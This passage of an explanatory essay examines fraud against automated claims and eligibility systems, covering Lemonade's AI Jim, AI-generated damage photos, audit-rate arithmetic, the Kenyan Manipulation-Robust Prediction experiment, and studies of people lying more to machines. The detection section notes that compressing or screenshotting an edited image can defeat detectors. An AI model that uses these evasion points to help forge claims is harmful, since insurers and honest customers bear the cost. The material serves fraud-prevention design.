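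4. She records a video explaining the claim and enters her bank details.
5. Anti-fraud software looks for warning signs, such as the same face appearing under several names. Many insurers combine such signs into a risk score.
6. If nothing stops the claim, AI Jim pays it. Otherwise it passes the claim to a human specialist, who can also see the customer's insurance history and risk indicators.

Almost everything the customer supplies in these steps is self-report. A genuine receipt shows that she bought the coat, but she may have returned it or still have it. A police report mostly repeats what she told the police, although lying to them raises F, the penalty if the lie fails. The independent records are the insurer's own, such as the policy and earlier claims, and whatever other insurers share.

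### What the bot may pay and what it may refuse

Lemonade automated roughly 55% of its claims at the end of 2025, the same figure its chief claims officer had given that March in Claims Journal's *Lemonade Embraced AI in Claims From Inception* (2025). The company's claims page says it handles about 40% instantly. That page may be out of date, or the 55% may be higher because it also includes "near-instant" payments. Neither figure measures how many of the paid claims were honest, and Lemonade lists overpaying claims among the risks of its AI.

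The limits on automatic payment depend at least partly on the type of claim. Lemonade pays many simple theft claims and standard pet claims almost at once, while property damage and liability claims may take longer. AI Jim hands over any claim that raises concerns or that it is "not authorized to settle".

Pet claims are a sensible choice for instant payment because the insurer can confirm the vet's invoice with the clinic, and few people would put a healthy dog through surgery for the money. Simple thefts are a more surprising choice. A theft leaves nothing to inspect, and a customer who falsely reports a coat stolen can keep it and collect its full price. Paying theft claims instantly makes sense only if the amounts are small or the other checks are good.

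In May 2021, Lemonade boasted on Twitter that its AI could pick up "non-verbal cues" of fraud in claim videos. After an outcry, Lemonade (2021) explained that it had meant face matching, which flags claims filed by the same person under different identities, and that human investigators review those flags. It added, "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims."

Lemonade's filing for its stock market listing a year earlier had described the bot as "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention". A spokeswoman reconciled the two statements in KTVZ's *This $5 billion insurance company likes to talk up its AI*. She said that AI Jim is a brand name and that the bot may reject claims under preset rules, but artificial intelligence does not make that decision. The finance chief gave two examples of such claims in Claims Journal's *Lemonade’s Tweet About AI-Driven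 Fraud Detection Sparks Public Relations Crisis* (2021): a claim on a policy that has not yet taken effect, and a claim for a loss smaller than the deductible. The report for 2025 still refers to claims that AI Jim has "paid or declined" within seconds, which fits the spokeswoman's explanation.

The distinction is useful, even if it may sound like public relations. A bot that refuses a claim because the policy began on 3 May and the theft happened on 1 May has not accused the customer of lying, and she can check both dates. If a model refused her claim because her video looked suspicious, it would be making an accusation she could hardly answer. But preset rules don't guarantee fairness. Michigan's MiDAS also used if-then rules, and it did harm because some of them treated a missed deadline or a clumsy answer as dishonesty. A rule that refuses claims without accusing anyone can also invite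 lies, since a customer who knows about it can say the theft happened on 4 May.

### How image generation lowers the cost of a lie

Before image generators, a customer who wanted to make a false claim for damage to her car could damage it herself, pay somebody to forge pictures, or copy a photograph from the internet and hope that the insurer did not find the original. Now she can use an image generator to add a dent to a real photograph of her own car. The number plate, driveway and light are genuine, and there is no earlier copy of the picture for the insurer to find. She can also generate a matching repair invoice. This reduces c, the cost of preparing the lie, and also p, the probability that the insurer catches it, because a search for copies finds nothing.

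SAS's *Can you spot the fake claim?* shows how little effort it takes to fake evidence for a claim. The company, which sells fraud detection software, used a series of AI prompts to produce examples of common insurance scams. Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025), in *Accidents that never happened*, a report for the consulting firm Milliman, consider motor insurers particularly exposed, partly because claims systems designed for phones make it easy to submit faked files.

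Cheaper fakes probably matter most for small claims. Suppose a convincing set of forged photographs once cost $200. Buying one to support a $150 claim would have lost money even if the insurer never checked. If the photographs are free, the $150 claim becomes profitable unless the insurer has some chance of catching it. A $10,000 fraud was already worth $200 of preparation, so free photographs barely change its profit. Operators tend to automate small claims on the assumption that hardly anyone would bother to fake them, and that assumption is now less safe.

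### What insurers have measured

Aviva (2026), a large British insurer, detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, which it called a record. Part of the increase comes from Aviva's purchase of Direct Line in July 2025, since the total includes Direct Line's brands for the first time. *Fraud on the rise but fraudsters facing the consequences* (Aviva, 2025) reports over 6,000 fraudulent claims worth more than £60 million in the first half of the year, before the purchase. Doubling those figures gives about 12,000 claims and £120 million for a year without Direct Line. This is a rough estimate, because fraud may not be spread evenly over the year and a "suspect" claim may not be the same as a "fraudulent" one.

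Aviva's figures without Direct Line are better evidence of a trend. The value of detected motor fraud rose by 39%, and home insurance fraud rose by 15%. In liability insurance, the value rose by 32% while case numbers stayed about the same. Aviva also describes a shift from staged collisions to real claims with inflated costs. Even these figures could have risen because the insurer got better at detecting fraud or because repairs became more expensive. Aviva says it sees a growing number of claims with AI-generated images, mostly in motor insurance, but it did not publish a count.

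These totals are a poor guide to instant payments because the average suspect claim was about £12,700 (£233 million divided by 18,400), many times the price of a parka. Investigators may look harder at large claims, so the scarcity of small ones in such figures is weak evidence that small claims are honest.

Surveys can measure attitudes that claims data don't show. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) surveyed 1,000 US consumers and 300 managers and executives who handle claims. Verisk sells anti-fraud services, so it benefits when insurers worry about fraud.

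Of the consumers surveyed, 36% said they were at least somewhat likely to make a minor edit to support a claim, even if it broke the insurer's rules, including 55% of Generation Z and 12% of baby boomers. A minor edit could be innocent, and 52% thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see. Far fewer accepted exaggerating the damage (15%) or creating a picture of damage that never happened (13%). These percentages are not fraud rates, because people may never do what they find acceptable, or may not admit in a survey to doing it.

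Among the claims managers, 99% had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, and 66% believed that such fraud goes undetected often or very often. The 99% shows that the fraud is widespread across companies but not how often it occurs, because a manager who has seen one fake in a career counts the same as one who sees ten a week. The 66% reflects the managers' opinions, since they cannot count fraud they did not catch.

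There appears to be no reliable industry figure for the share of claims that are dishonest. An insurer could estimate its own share by choosing claims at random, including ones that look perfect, and investigating each thoroughly. If it found 20 dishonest claims among 500, its estimate would be 4%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The estimate would still miss lies that an investigation can't uncover, such as a convincing false report of a theft.

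### Telling real photographs from generated ones

People are poor at telling whether an image is real. In an online game that Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft reported on in 2025, more than 12,500 players made about 287,000 such judgements and were right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They did best with portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. A photograph of a dented bumper has no face in it, so it is probably among the harder images to judge. Claims staff have more practice than the players did, but Gaweda and colleagues write that even highly trained experts struggle to identify manipulated images.

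Detection software does better in favourable conditions but loses much of its advantage outside them. Another 2025 study, Deepfake-Eval-2024, tested detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media and elsewhere online in 2024. Open-source image detectors scored 45% lower than on earlier benchmarks on a standard measure of how well they rank fakes above genuine pictures. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. The exact drop may not carry over to insurance, because the test used pictures from public life and newer image generators have appeared since. The general problem probably does carry over, because developers cannot train detectors on generators that do not exist yet.

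Edits to claim photographs can be hard to detect. Many detectors rely on fine pixel patterns that a screenshot or a messaging app's compression can destroy, which gives a dishonest claimant an easy way to hide an edit. If the claimant adds one dent to a real photograph, most of the picture is still genuine, and a detector that judges the whole image may pass it. Honest customers also crop, brighten and compress their pictures, so a detector that treats every sign of editing as suspicious will flag many genuine claims.

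Few public tests appear to measure how accurately detectors judge damage photographs after compression and partial editing. An insurer can run such a test on its own past claims, using edited copies of real pictures, and should record how often the detector flags honest pictures and how often it misses fakes. Asked about their main difficulties in Verisk's survey, 38% of claims managers said that detection tools miss too many fraudulent submissions, and 35% said that they produce too many false alarms. Of those surveyed, 58% felt very confident of detecting edits to real pictures and videos, but only 32% felt very confident of detecting deepfakes.

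### Controlling how the customer makes the evidence

An insurer can avoid some of this contest by refusing to accept any file the customer chooses to upload.

| Method | What it can establish | What a liar can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks an uploaded picture | Whether the pixels look generated or edited | Try another generator, or compress the picture |
| The customer takes the picture inside the insurer's app | That it came from a phone's camera at a certain time | Photograph a screen, or tamper with the phone |
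| The camera attaches signed origin data | Which device made the file, and what recorded edits followed | Photograph a screen with a camera that signs its pictures |
| An employee guides a live video call | That the object exists and looks right from unexpected angles | Show old damage, or substitute a generated video feed |
| An inspector visits | The object's physical condition | Lie about when or how the damage happened |

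Requiring customers to take photographs inside the app is cheap and prevents the easiest deception, uploading a file made elsewhere. Customers can still photograph a screen unless the app checks for this. Live video is harder to fool because an employee can ask the customer to walk round the car, open the door or put a hand on the dent. As with the video weighing that British pharmacies may use, the customer cannot prepare for every request. Live video takes up an employee's time, so it suits audits better than routine claims.

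Signed origin data lets an insurer verify a picture's history without guessing from its pixels. A camera or phone signs each picture with a secret key when it takes it, and any later change to the file breaks the signature unless an approved program records the edit. But the signature is only as trustworthy as the device. In 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer found that one of its cameras would sign a picture it had not taken. Many honest customers own phones that don't sign pictures, so for now a missing signature is weak evidence of fraud.

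These methods prove less than they may seem to. An inspector can confirm a dent but may be unable to tell whether it happened last week or before the policy began. A customer reporting a theft has nothing to film, and may not have a camera if her phone was stolen. Someone else's records provide better evidence for theft claims. A shop can confirm that the customer did not return the coat she says was stolen, and a phone network can confirm that she had her stolen handset blocked.

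### How many claims to audit

Since the insurer cannot afford live video or an inspection for every claim, it needs to know how many to select. Assume that it audits a random share of claims before paying, and that an audit always finds the lie. The audit rate is then the same as the detection rate p, so the break-even formula from the stimulant example also gives the audit rate that removes the gain from an invented loss worth V:

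p = (V − c)/(V + F)

If a customer invents a $1,000 loss, the penalty is $4,000 and preparing the claim costs nothing, then p = $1,000/$5,000 = 20%. At that audit rate, the customer has an 80% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 20% chance of losing $4,000, so the expected gain and expected loss are both $800. If the insurer audits slightly more than 20% of claims, a person who cares only about money will not lie.

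This calculation assumes that audits find every lie and that every caught liar pays the penalty, and both assumptions favor the insurer. If audits find only a share d of lies, and only a share e of caught liars pay, the audit rate becomes (V − c)/(d(V + eF)).

| Change to the example | Audit rate that removes the gain |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Preparing the lie costs $200 | 16% |
| The insurer audits after paying and cannot recover the $1,000 | 25% |
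| Audits find half of the lies | 40% |
| One caught liar in ten pays the penalty | 71% |
| Nobody pays a penalty | 100% |
| Audits find half of the lies, and one caught liar in ten pays | No rate is high enough |

Audits that detect fewer than a fifth of lies cannot deter this customer, even if the insurer audits every claim and collects every penalty. Questioning customers would therefore not deter this one if staff caught only about one liar in ten, as doctors did with actors posing as patients. An image detector would also fail if people could evade it by taking a screenshot of the image.

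Enforcement may be the weaker assumption. Aviva reports that its most serious cases in 2025 led to 37 years of custodial and suspended sentences. Even if the average sentence were only six months, that would be 74 people, compared with 18,400 suspect claims. For most people who lie to an insurer, the likely penalties are a refused claim, a cancelled policy and trouble getting insurance later. But deterrence depends on what customers believe, and they may expect worse. In the Verisk survey, 60% of consumers expected legal action or criminal charges for altering a claim photo or document. Only 21% thought insurers were very likely to detect an edit to a real picture or video, so their estimate of p may do less to deter them.

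Insurers can penalize exaggeration without going to court by rejecting the whole claim, as Aviva does with home claims. Suppose a customer adds $500 to a claim for $2,000 of genuine water damage. Getting caught costs her the $2,000, so p = $500/$2,500, again 20%. A person who invents an entire claim has no genuine part to lose, so the rule deters padding much better than outright invention. It also makes a false accusation much more expensive for an honest customer, who loses the whole payment over one misread photograph.

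The formula can also set a limit on what an AI system may pay. Solving it for V gives the value of the largest lie that a given audit rate makes unprofitable, V = (pF + c)/(1 − p). If the penalty is $4,000 and preparing the lie costs nothing, auditing 5% of claims makes lies worth up to about $211 unprofitable. The limit rises to about $444 at a 10% audit rate and $1,000 at 20%. To pay larger claims automatically, an insurer has to audit more claims, catch more lies with each audit, or make its penalties more credible.

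If each audit costs $100, auditing 20% of claims adds an average of $20 to the cost of handling a claim. Lemonade says it reduced that cost from $65 to $14 for pet claims, so the audits would more than double it. They would still be worthwhile if they prevented a made-up $1,000 loss in more than 2% of claims.

### Why insurers may stop auditing

Economists have studied this problem since Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on costly state verification. In his model, one party knows what happened, such as how large a loss was, and the other can find out only by paying for a check. If an insurer announces in advance which claims it will check, it has to pay the same amount on every unchecked claim. Otherwise, everyone with a smaller loss would report whichever unchecked claim paid the most.

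An automatic payment limit violates this condition. If an insurer pays any claim below $300 without checking, a customer with a $50 loss has a reason to report $299. A cluster of claims just under the limit would suggest that customers had found it. Townsend also showed that random checks can work better than fixed ones, because the insurer can deter lies about every amount without checking every claim.

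His model assumes that the insurer will carry out the checks it promised. Pierre Picard examined the problem with this assumption in a 1996 paper on insurance fraud. If audits deter all fraud, the insurer is paying for audits that find only honest claims. It will be tempted to stop auditing, and once customers notice, lying becomes profitable again. Without a binding commitment to audit, the market settles with some fraud and some auditing.

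In a simplified model, an insurer that considers only the current claim will audit it if the expected saving covers the cost. If an audit costs $100 and always detects a $1,000 lie, the insurer will audit when at least 10% of claims are lies. Below 10%, each audit loses money on average, so the remaining fraud goes unaudited. For $200 claims, the threshold is 50%. Insurers therefore have the least incentive to keep auditing small claims, which are also the ones they prefer to automate.

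Software makes the promise to audit easier to keep. A program can keep selecting one claim in five at random, even after months of honest claims, and cheap controlled capture reduces the cost of each audit. A manager can still switch the program off, as Michigan's benefits agency did with its filters in April 2020. Picard suggested that a common agency could subsidise audits, so that each insurer would pay less for them and be less tempted to skip them.

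### Audits guided by a score

Random selection wastes most audits on honest people. In a 2009 paper, Georges Dionne, Florence Giuliano and Pierre Picard modelled how an insurer should use fraud signals instead, and calibrated the model with data from a large European insurer. The best policy in the model is a "red flags" strategy, which sends a claim to investigators when fraud is likely enough given its signals. The threshold should be lower than the one that maximises money recovered from audited claims, because each audit also discourages other customers from lying. An insurer that judges its investigators only by what they recover will therefore audit too little.

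A good score can deter lies with far fewer audits. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are lies, and the score flags 60% of those and 5% of the honest claims. The insurer audits the 775 flagged claims, of which 300 are lies. A liar now faces a 60% chance of an audit, three times the rate that deters a $1,000 lie, although the insurer audits fewer than 8% of claims. Most of the people it audits are still honest because, as in Michigan, honest claims far outnumber lies. The insurer should therefore begin an audit by asking for better evidence and should not treat the flag as proof.

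This works as long as liars cannot tell what raises the score. The 2009 model allows for some manipulation of the signals, but a customer who learns to avoid all of them will not be audited. If she tells others which receipt and wording went through, fraud as measured by the score will fall while the insurer pays more fraudulent claims. The people who build the score learn whether a claim was honest only when somebody investigates it. If investigators see only flagged claims, the data will never contain the lies that the score misses.

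Auditing some unflagged claims at random deals with both problems. If the insurer audits 500 of them and finds 20 lies, it learns that about 4% of the claims it considers safe are false, and it can use those 20 examples to improve the score. Auditing 5% of unflagged claims would not deter a customer who can evade the score from inventing a $1,000 loss. With a $4,000 penalty, that rate removes the expected profit only from lies of up to about $211. Until the insurer has evidence that its score is hard to evade, $211 is therefore the safer limit for paying unflagged claims automatically.

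## A field experiment that paid people to game an algorithm

An insurer's fraud score deters lies only while customers cannot tell what raises it. An operator could instead choose a rule that still works after people learn it. Computer scientists call the problem of finding such a rule strategic classification. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a solution in Kenya by paying people to fool an algorithm.

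### Choosing a rule that people will try to beat

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school might count books when deciding whom to admit. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

Their model is a game in which the designer publishes a rule, and each applicant then decides whether to change anything about herself before the designer applies it. An applicant who would be refused looks for the cheapest change that would get her accepted, and makes it if it costs less than acceptance is worth to her. The designer wants decisions that fit what applicants were like before they changed anything, so she picks the rule that best achieves this after everyone has responded. Nobody gets caught in this game, so the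 condition for a profitable lie reduces to V > c.

Hardt and colleagues showed that a computer can quickly find a nearly optimal rule when the costs of gaming have a simple structure, such as when looking bookish costs only the price of the extra books. For costs in general, the problem is computationally intractable. Their method beat a standard classifier on review spam from a Brazilian social network, even when there was only a little gaming.

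### Two features, one cheap to fake

Suppose a charity pays cash grants by formula. In its past data, the right grant rises by $1 for each point on a hardship questionnaire and by $1 for each point on an index built from wage records. The two scores are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Changing the wage records would cost applicants more than they could gain from it, but the questionnaire is easy to fake, as photographs of damage are now.

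Half of the applicants exaggerate on the questionnaire in proportion to the reward, by 60 points if each point pays $1 and by 30 if it pays 50 cents. The other half answer honestly whatever the reward.

If the charity pays w dollars per questionnaire point, an exaggerator gains w × 60w = 60w². The charity can estimate the average exaggeration and take 30w² off everyone's grant, but exaggerators then still get 30w² too much and honest applicants get 30w² too little. A lower w shrinks this error and creates another, because the charity ignores part of the real difference in hardship. The mean squared error is

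100(1 − w)² + 900w⁴

| Payment per questionnaire point | Average shortfall for honest applicants | Typical error in a grant (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| $0.50 | $7.50 | $9.01 |
| $0.33 | $3.33 | $7.45 |
| Nothing | $0 | $10.00 |

The best weight for the questionnaire is a third of the weight suggested by past data, while the wage index keeps its full weight of a dollar. Despite the cheating, giving the questionnaire a small weight makes the grants more accurate than dropping it, because half of the answers are honest.

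If every applicant exaggerated by the same 60 points, the charity could subtract $60 from every grant and leave both weights unchanged. Björkegren and colleagues made this point in an earlier version of their paper. Exaggeration makes the grants less accurate only because some people exaggerate more than others, although even uniform exaggeration wastes everyone's effort.

When two features overlap, the designer may also need to raise the weight on the one that is harder to manipulate. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, the best rule cut the weight on an easily manipulated feature from 3.01 to 0.29 and raised the weight on a related feature that was harder to manipulate from 0.10 to 0.50. They also simulated the common practice of retraining a model on the latest data whenever it goes wrong. The retrained rule never settled, alternating between relying on the easily manipulated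 feature and ignoring it.

### The phone app in Nairobi

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Each installed an app that ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, text messages, battery level and location.

The app imitated digital lenders, which use similar data to decide who gets a small loan. About 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan at the time. In 2015, Bloomberg reported that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, then taken $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid cash according to its guesses about participants.

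Each week, participants could accept a "challenge" on their phones, and they received their earnings by mobile money. The challenges came in three forms:

- In control weeks, participants got a flat payment and used their phones as usual.
- A simple challenge paid for one behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few challenges deducted money instead.
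- A complex challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner.

The researchers used the control weeks and simple challenges to build their formulas, and the complex challenges to test them.

### Putting a price on each behaviour

The researchers used the simple challenges to estimate how much it costs people to change each behaviour. They assumed that changing a behaviour by d costs ½kd², where k differs between behaviours, so each further change costs more than the last. A person who earns r cents per action then changes the behaviour by r/k. Since the researchers chose r at random and observed the change, they could estimate k.

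The estimated k was 0.035 for text messages sent and 0.480 for calls made. By these estimates, sending 100 extra texts in a week costs a typical participant $1.75 in money and trouble, while making 100 extra calls costs $24. Incoming calls were even harder to change, presumably because someone else has to make them.

Estimates for single behaviours were noisy. For example, each cent of reward produced about 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16. But the effect across all the rewarded behaviours together was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

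People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier. When differences that the survey did not explain are also counted, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### What happened when people knew the rule

The researchers built two formulas for each characteristic they wanted to guess. The standard formula used LASSO, a common method that fits a weighted sum to past data and drops weak predictors. This formula assumes people will keep behaving as before. The manipulation-aware formula used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond to it. Both used at most three behaviours, so that participants could read them on a small screen.

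For income, the standard formula subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. The manipulation-aware formula subtracted 0.107 cents for each text and added 0.542 cents for each call, so it relied much less on texts, which were easier to manipulate, and only slightly less on calls.

Participants were randomly assigned a characteristic to imitate, a formula for assessing them, and whether they would see that formula. Those who saw it got a plain-language version and a calculator to work out their earnings. The rest knew only which characteristic to imitate and the reward. The table gives the typical gap (again the root mean square), across all eight characteristics, between what the app paid participants and what it should have paid them based on their true characteristics.

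| Situation | Standard formula | Manipulation-aware formula |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants knew the formula, the manipulation-aware version had an 11% smaller error (p = 0.021). This comparison uses 2,544 person-weeks, each being one participant's results for one week. When the formula was hidden, the advantage was only 2% and could easily be chance (p = 0.089). The protection slightly reduces accuracy when nobody has a reason to change their behavior, as the first row shows.

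Disclosing the standard formula increased its error by 23%. If the operator instead disclosed the manipulation-aware version, the error would be 9.3% higher than with the hidden standard formula. Switching formulas thus removed about 59% of the increase in error from disclosure, although that estimate has a standard error of nearly 19 percentage points.

Participants who did not know the formula were bad at guessing it. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that paid, compared with 75.4% among those who saw the formula. Many of those changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

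The income challenge is a good illustration but poor evidence. It included only 164 person-weeks with the formula disclosed, and the manipulation-aware formula's 5% advantage could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

### How far the result carries

This was apparently the first field test of such a rule against real manipulation, and the American Economic Review's *Forthcoming Articles* page lists the paper as accepted. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say they chose characteristics partly because the two formulas for predicting them differed enough. The 11% is therefore probably larger than the gain for a characteristic picked at random. More reassuringly, the advantage was 12% when they excluded participants who had already been paid in a simple challenge for a behaviour in the formula.

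Phone use also predicted people's characteristics poorly, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income. A formula with better predictors would normally give them larger weights, so people would have more reason to fake them. A service with better data might therefore lose more from disclosure than the Kenyan app did.

The cost model was better at ranking formulas than at predicting losses. It forecast an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard formula, but the actual error was only $4.64. An operator could reasonably use such a model to choose between two rules, but not to decide how much to set aside for fraud.

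Participants were also not lying. The researchers had invited them to change their behaviour, and those who earned money for texts really sent them. They faced no penalty and had little reason to feel guilty, which should make gaming more common. But making 100 calls takes much more effort than claiming to have made them, and $10 is a small prize, both of which should make gaming less common. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people respond to a rule once they understand it, but it doesn't estimate how many would lie to get a stimulant.

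Measuring the costs took months of randomised payments, which few operators will want to repeat. The researchers also tried asking 171 people, most of them online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a formula built from the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income and none for intelligence. Cost estimates also go out of date. For example, an estimate of the cost of forging a photograph of a dented car would have needed revising once image generators arrived.

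The method would be harder to apply to a language model that reads free-text applications, because the model has no short list of weights to adjust and applicants can reword their stories with little effort. An operator could still borrow the experiment's design by paying testers for each undeserved approval they get and recording what they change first.

### Faking a feature and really improving

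Some responses to a rule are welcome, so Björkegren and colleagues set aside behaviours that affect the outcome itself, such as studying to do well in a test, which leaves the student knowing more. Reading to a child might similarly help her, unlike buying books that go unread.

The same rule can lead people either to do what it was meant to encourage or to lie. Suppose an AI system renews a prescription only for patients who are up to date with their blood tests. One patient books her overdue test, while another falsely says she has had hers. If the system accepts patients' word, both get their tablets, and lying takes less time. Requiring the laboratory's result would make having the test the easiest way to get the renewal.

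A designer might therefore want to use only features that cause the outcome, but the resulting rule may be less accurate because many good predictors are symptoms rather than causes.

### The burden on honest people

A designer who expects gaming can also raise the threshold for approval. Suppose that people with at least 50 points deserve approval, and that anyone can fake up to 20 points with less effort than approval is worth to them. A threshold of 50 lets in people who really have 30. Raising it to 70 keeps out someone with 45 points, who can only reach 65. But someone with 60 points, who deserves approval and used to get it without faking any points, now has to fake 10 or be refused.

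Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule as the average cost deserving people must bear to get approved. They prove that making a rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming must increase the social burden, assuming that looking better qualified always costs more. Among the rules worth considering, the most accurate one for the institution also imposes the highest social burden, so they recommend a compromise between the two. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method that lets the designer control this trade-off.

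Milli and colleagues show that the burden can also be heavier for disadvantaged groups, and that the gap grows as the institution's accuracy improves. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, a 2019 paper by Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, models groups that differ in how easily they can game a decision. The designer's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the group that can game more easily and wrongly refuses some members of the other. Subsidising the disadvantaged group can even leave both groups worse off. These mathematical results do not measure the size of the harm in any real service, but their main assumption is plausible given how much gaming ability varied among the Kenyan participants.

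Milli and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed set of features. Adding an independent check that honest people pass without doing anything, such as a match with an employer's wage report, can make decisions more accurate without asking more of those people. Operators therefore have good reason to look for better records before raising the threshold. This does not help people missing from those records, such as Michigan's self-employed hairdressers.

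### Should the rule be secret?

Operators often say that they must keep their rules secret because people would otherwise game them. The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that this is true in far fewer situations than operators claim. In their analysis, the danger of disclosing a feature depends on

- how loosely the feature is tied to what the decision should really depend on,
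- how easily people can change it, and
- whether their changes lead to wrong decisions.

The standard formula in Kenya did badly on all three counts. Text messages are a poor proxy for income, people can easily send more or fewer of them, and disclosing the formula made the payments less accurate. The British pharmacy questionnaire that listed the disqualifying medicines had the same weakness. Utah can safely publish its ban on controlled substances because no patient can change a drug's legal status.

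The experiment also offers some evidence for secrecy. The standard formula had an error of $3.78 when hidden, compared with $4.13 for the manipulation-aware formula when disclosed. An operator that cared only about accuracy and could keep its rule hidden would do better to hide the standard formula than to publish a manipulation-aware one.

Few operators can count on keeping their rule secret. The researchers protected the secret by never giving someone a hidden challenge after she had seen a formula for the same characteristic, but real applicants try again after a refusal and tell each other what worked. Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often reconstruct them from the decisions, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did. A rule that relies on secrecy may therefore fail suddenly, with no warning in the earlier data.

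Secrecy also harms honest people who need to correct a mistake. Michigan's claimants could hardly dispute averaged wages that nobody had shown them. An operator can tell applicants which facts counted against them without publishing every weight in its formula. It should also announce how often it audits, but not which cases it will randomly select next.

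## Whether people lie more to machines, and whether honesty prompts help

If people feel less guilt or embarrassment about lying to software than to an official, automation lowers c, the cost of the lie. To test whether people lie more to machines, researchers have let participants earn money by lying and varied whether a person or a machine receives their answer.

### Ten coin tosses at home

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each win they reported paid 2 Swiss francs (about $2), up to 20 francs. Nobody watched the tosses, and the researchers told the students beforehand that nobody would question their answers.

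A lucky student and a lying one look the same in this task, so the results don't show which students cheated. They do show how much a whole group cheated, because honest reports from many people would average very close to 50% wins. Let m be the share of losing tosses that students report as wins, and assume that nobody reports a win as a loss. The share of wins the group reports is then

r = 0.5 + 0.5m, so m = 2r − 1

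A group that reports 60% wins has misreported about 20% of its losing tosses.

| How students reported | Wins reported | Losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call to a person | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| Text chat with a person | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Voice call to a recorded voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 61.7% | 23.4% |

Students misreported about three times as many losing tosses on the form as on a call to a person. Speaking or typing made little difference, and neither did a human-sounding recording, so the presence of a real person seems to be what kept students honest. (The University of Michigan School of Information summarises the result as 9% of people cheating with a person and 22% with a machine, but those are shares of losing tosses, not of people.)

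The extra lies told to machines were mostly claims of improbably many wins. About 5.5% of people would get eight or more wins by chance, but 8.4% of students claimed that many when reporting to a person and 20.9% did when reporting to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins were about equally common either way. Students were apparently willing to exaggerate to a person as long as the total sounded believable, which fits the researchers' explanation that people care what others think of them.

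In a second experiment, 380 new students reported ten tosses on a form, then chose whether to report another ten on the form or on a call. About half chose each. For each extra win they had claimed in the first round, students were 3.8 percentage points more likely to choose the form, so likely cheaters preferred the machine. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could offer both channels and investigate the customers who avoid people.

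Choosing the form over a call looks like a weak signal of dishonesty. Only 88 students went on to the second round, and those who had chosen to call still misreported about 19% of their losing tosses, compared with 32% on the form. If the two groups were the same size, auditing only the form users would miss more than a third of the false reports. Many honest people also dislike phone calls or can't hear them well, and a liar who learned of the policy would phone instead.

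### When someone checks the answer

Unlike the Zurich students, participants in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) could be caught and penalized for lying. Each of 170 students drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number privately. One student per session then won €15 times the number reported, subject to a check by either the experimenter or a computer. Higher reported numbers were more likely to trigger a check, and larger lies were more likely to bring a penalty. The researchers had secretly put a 2 on 95 of the 100 cards, so almost any report above 2 was a lie.

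Under these rules, lying paid well. A winner who held a 2 and reported it got €30. If she reported a 6, she had a 60% chance of €90 and a 40% chance of €15, or €60 on average. Half of the students told the truth anyway.

| Who checked, and what students knew | Told the truth | Told the biggest possible lie |
|---|---|---|
| Person, rules disclosed | 52% | 13% |
| Computer, rules disclosed | 51% | 10% |
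| Person, rules hidden | 60% | 21% |
| Computer, rules hidden | 42% | 47% |

Students who knew the rules lied similarly to the computer and the person. When the rules were hidden, those who lied to the computer told bigger lies than those who lied to the person, but this comparison is based on 39 liars and is barely significant (p = 0.044). The evidence for a difference between disclosed and hidden rules with the computer is much stronger (p < 0.0001). The share of students who lied at all did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.435).

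This somewhat supports telling applicants how a system checks them, as well as how often. It also suggests that the extra lying to machines may shrink or disappear once a known check is in place. But only about one student in 17 won a prize, so the expected profit from the biggest lie was less than €2 when students decided whether to lie.

### Chatbots and insurance claims

Later experiments use chatbots and AI agents, and most find somewhat more dishonesty towards them than towards people. Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, in *No one is watching* (2026), asked 94 British adults about a traveller called Sam, whose airline had lost £500 worth of luggage and would pay up to £1,500 without proof. Participants expected Sam to claim £807 from an AI agent and £726 from an employee, so they expected most of the exaggeration even with a human.

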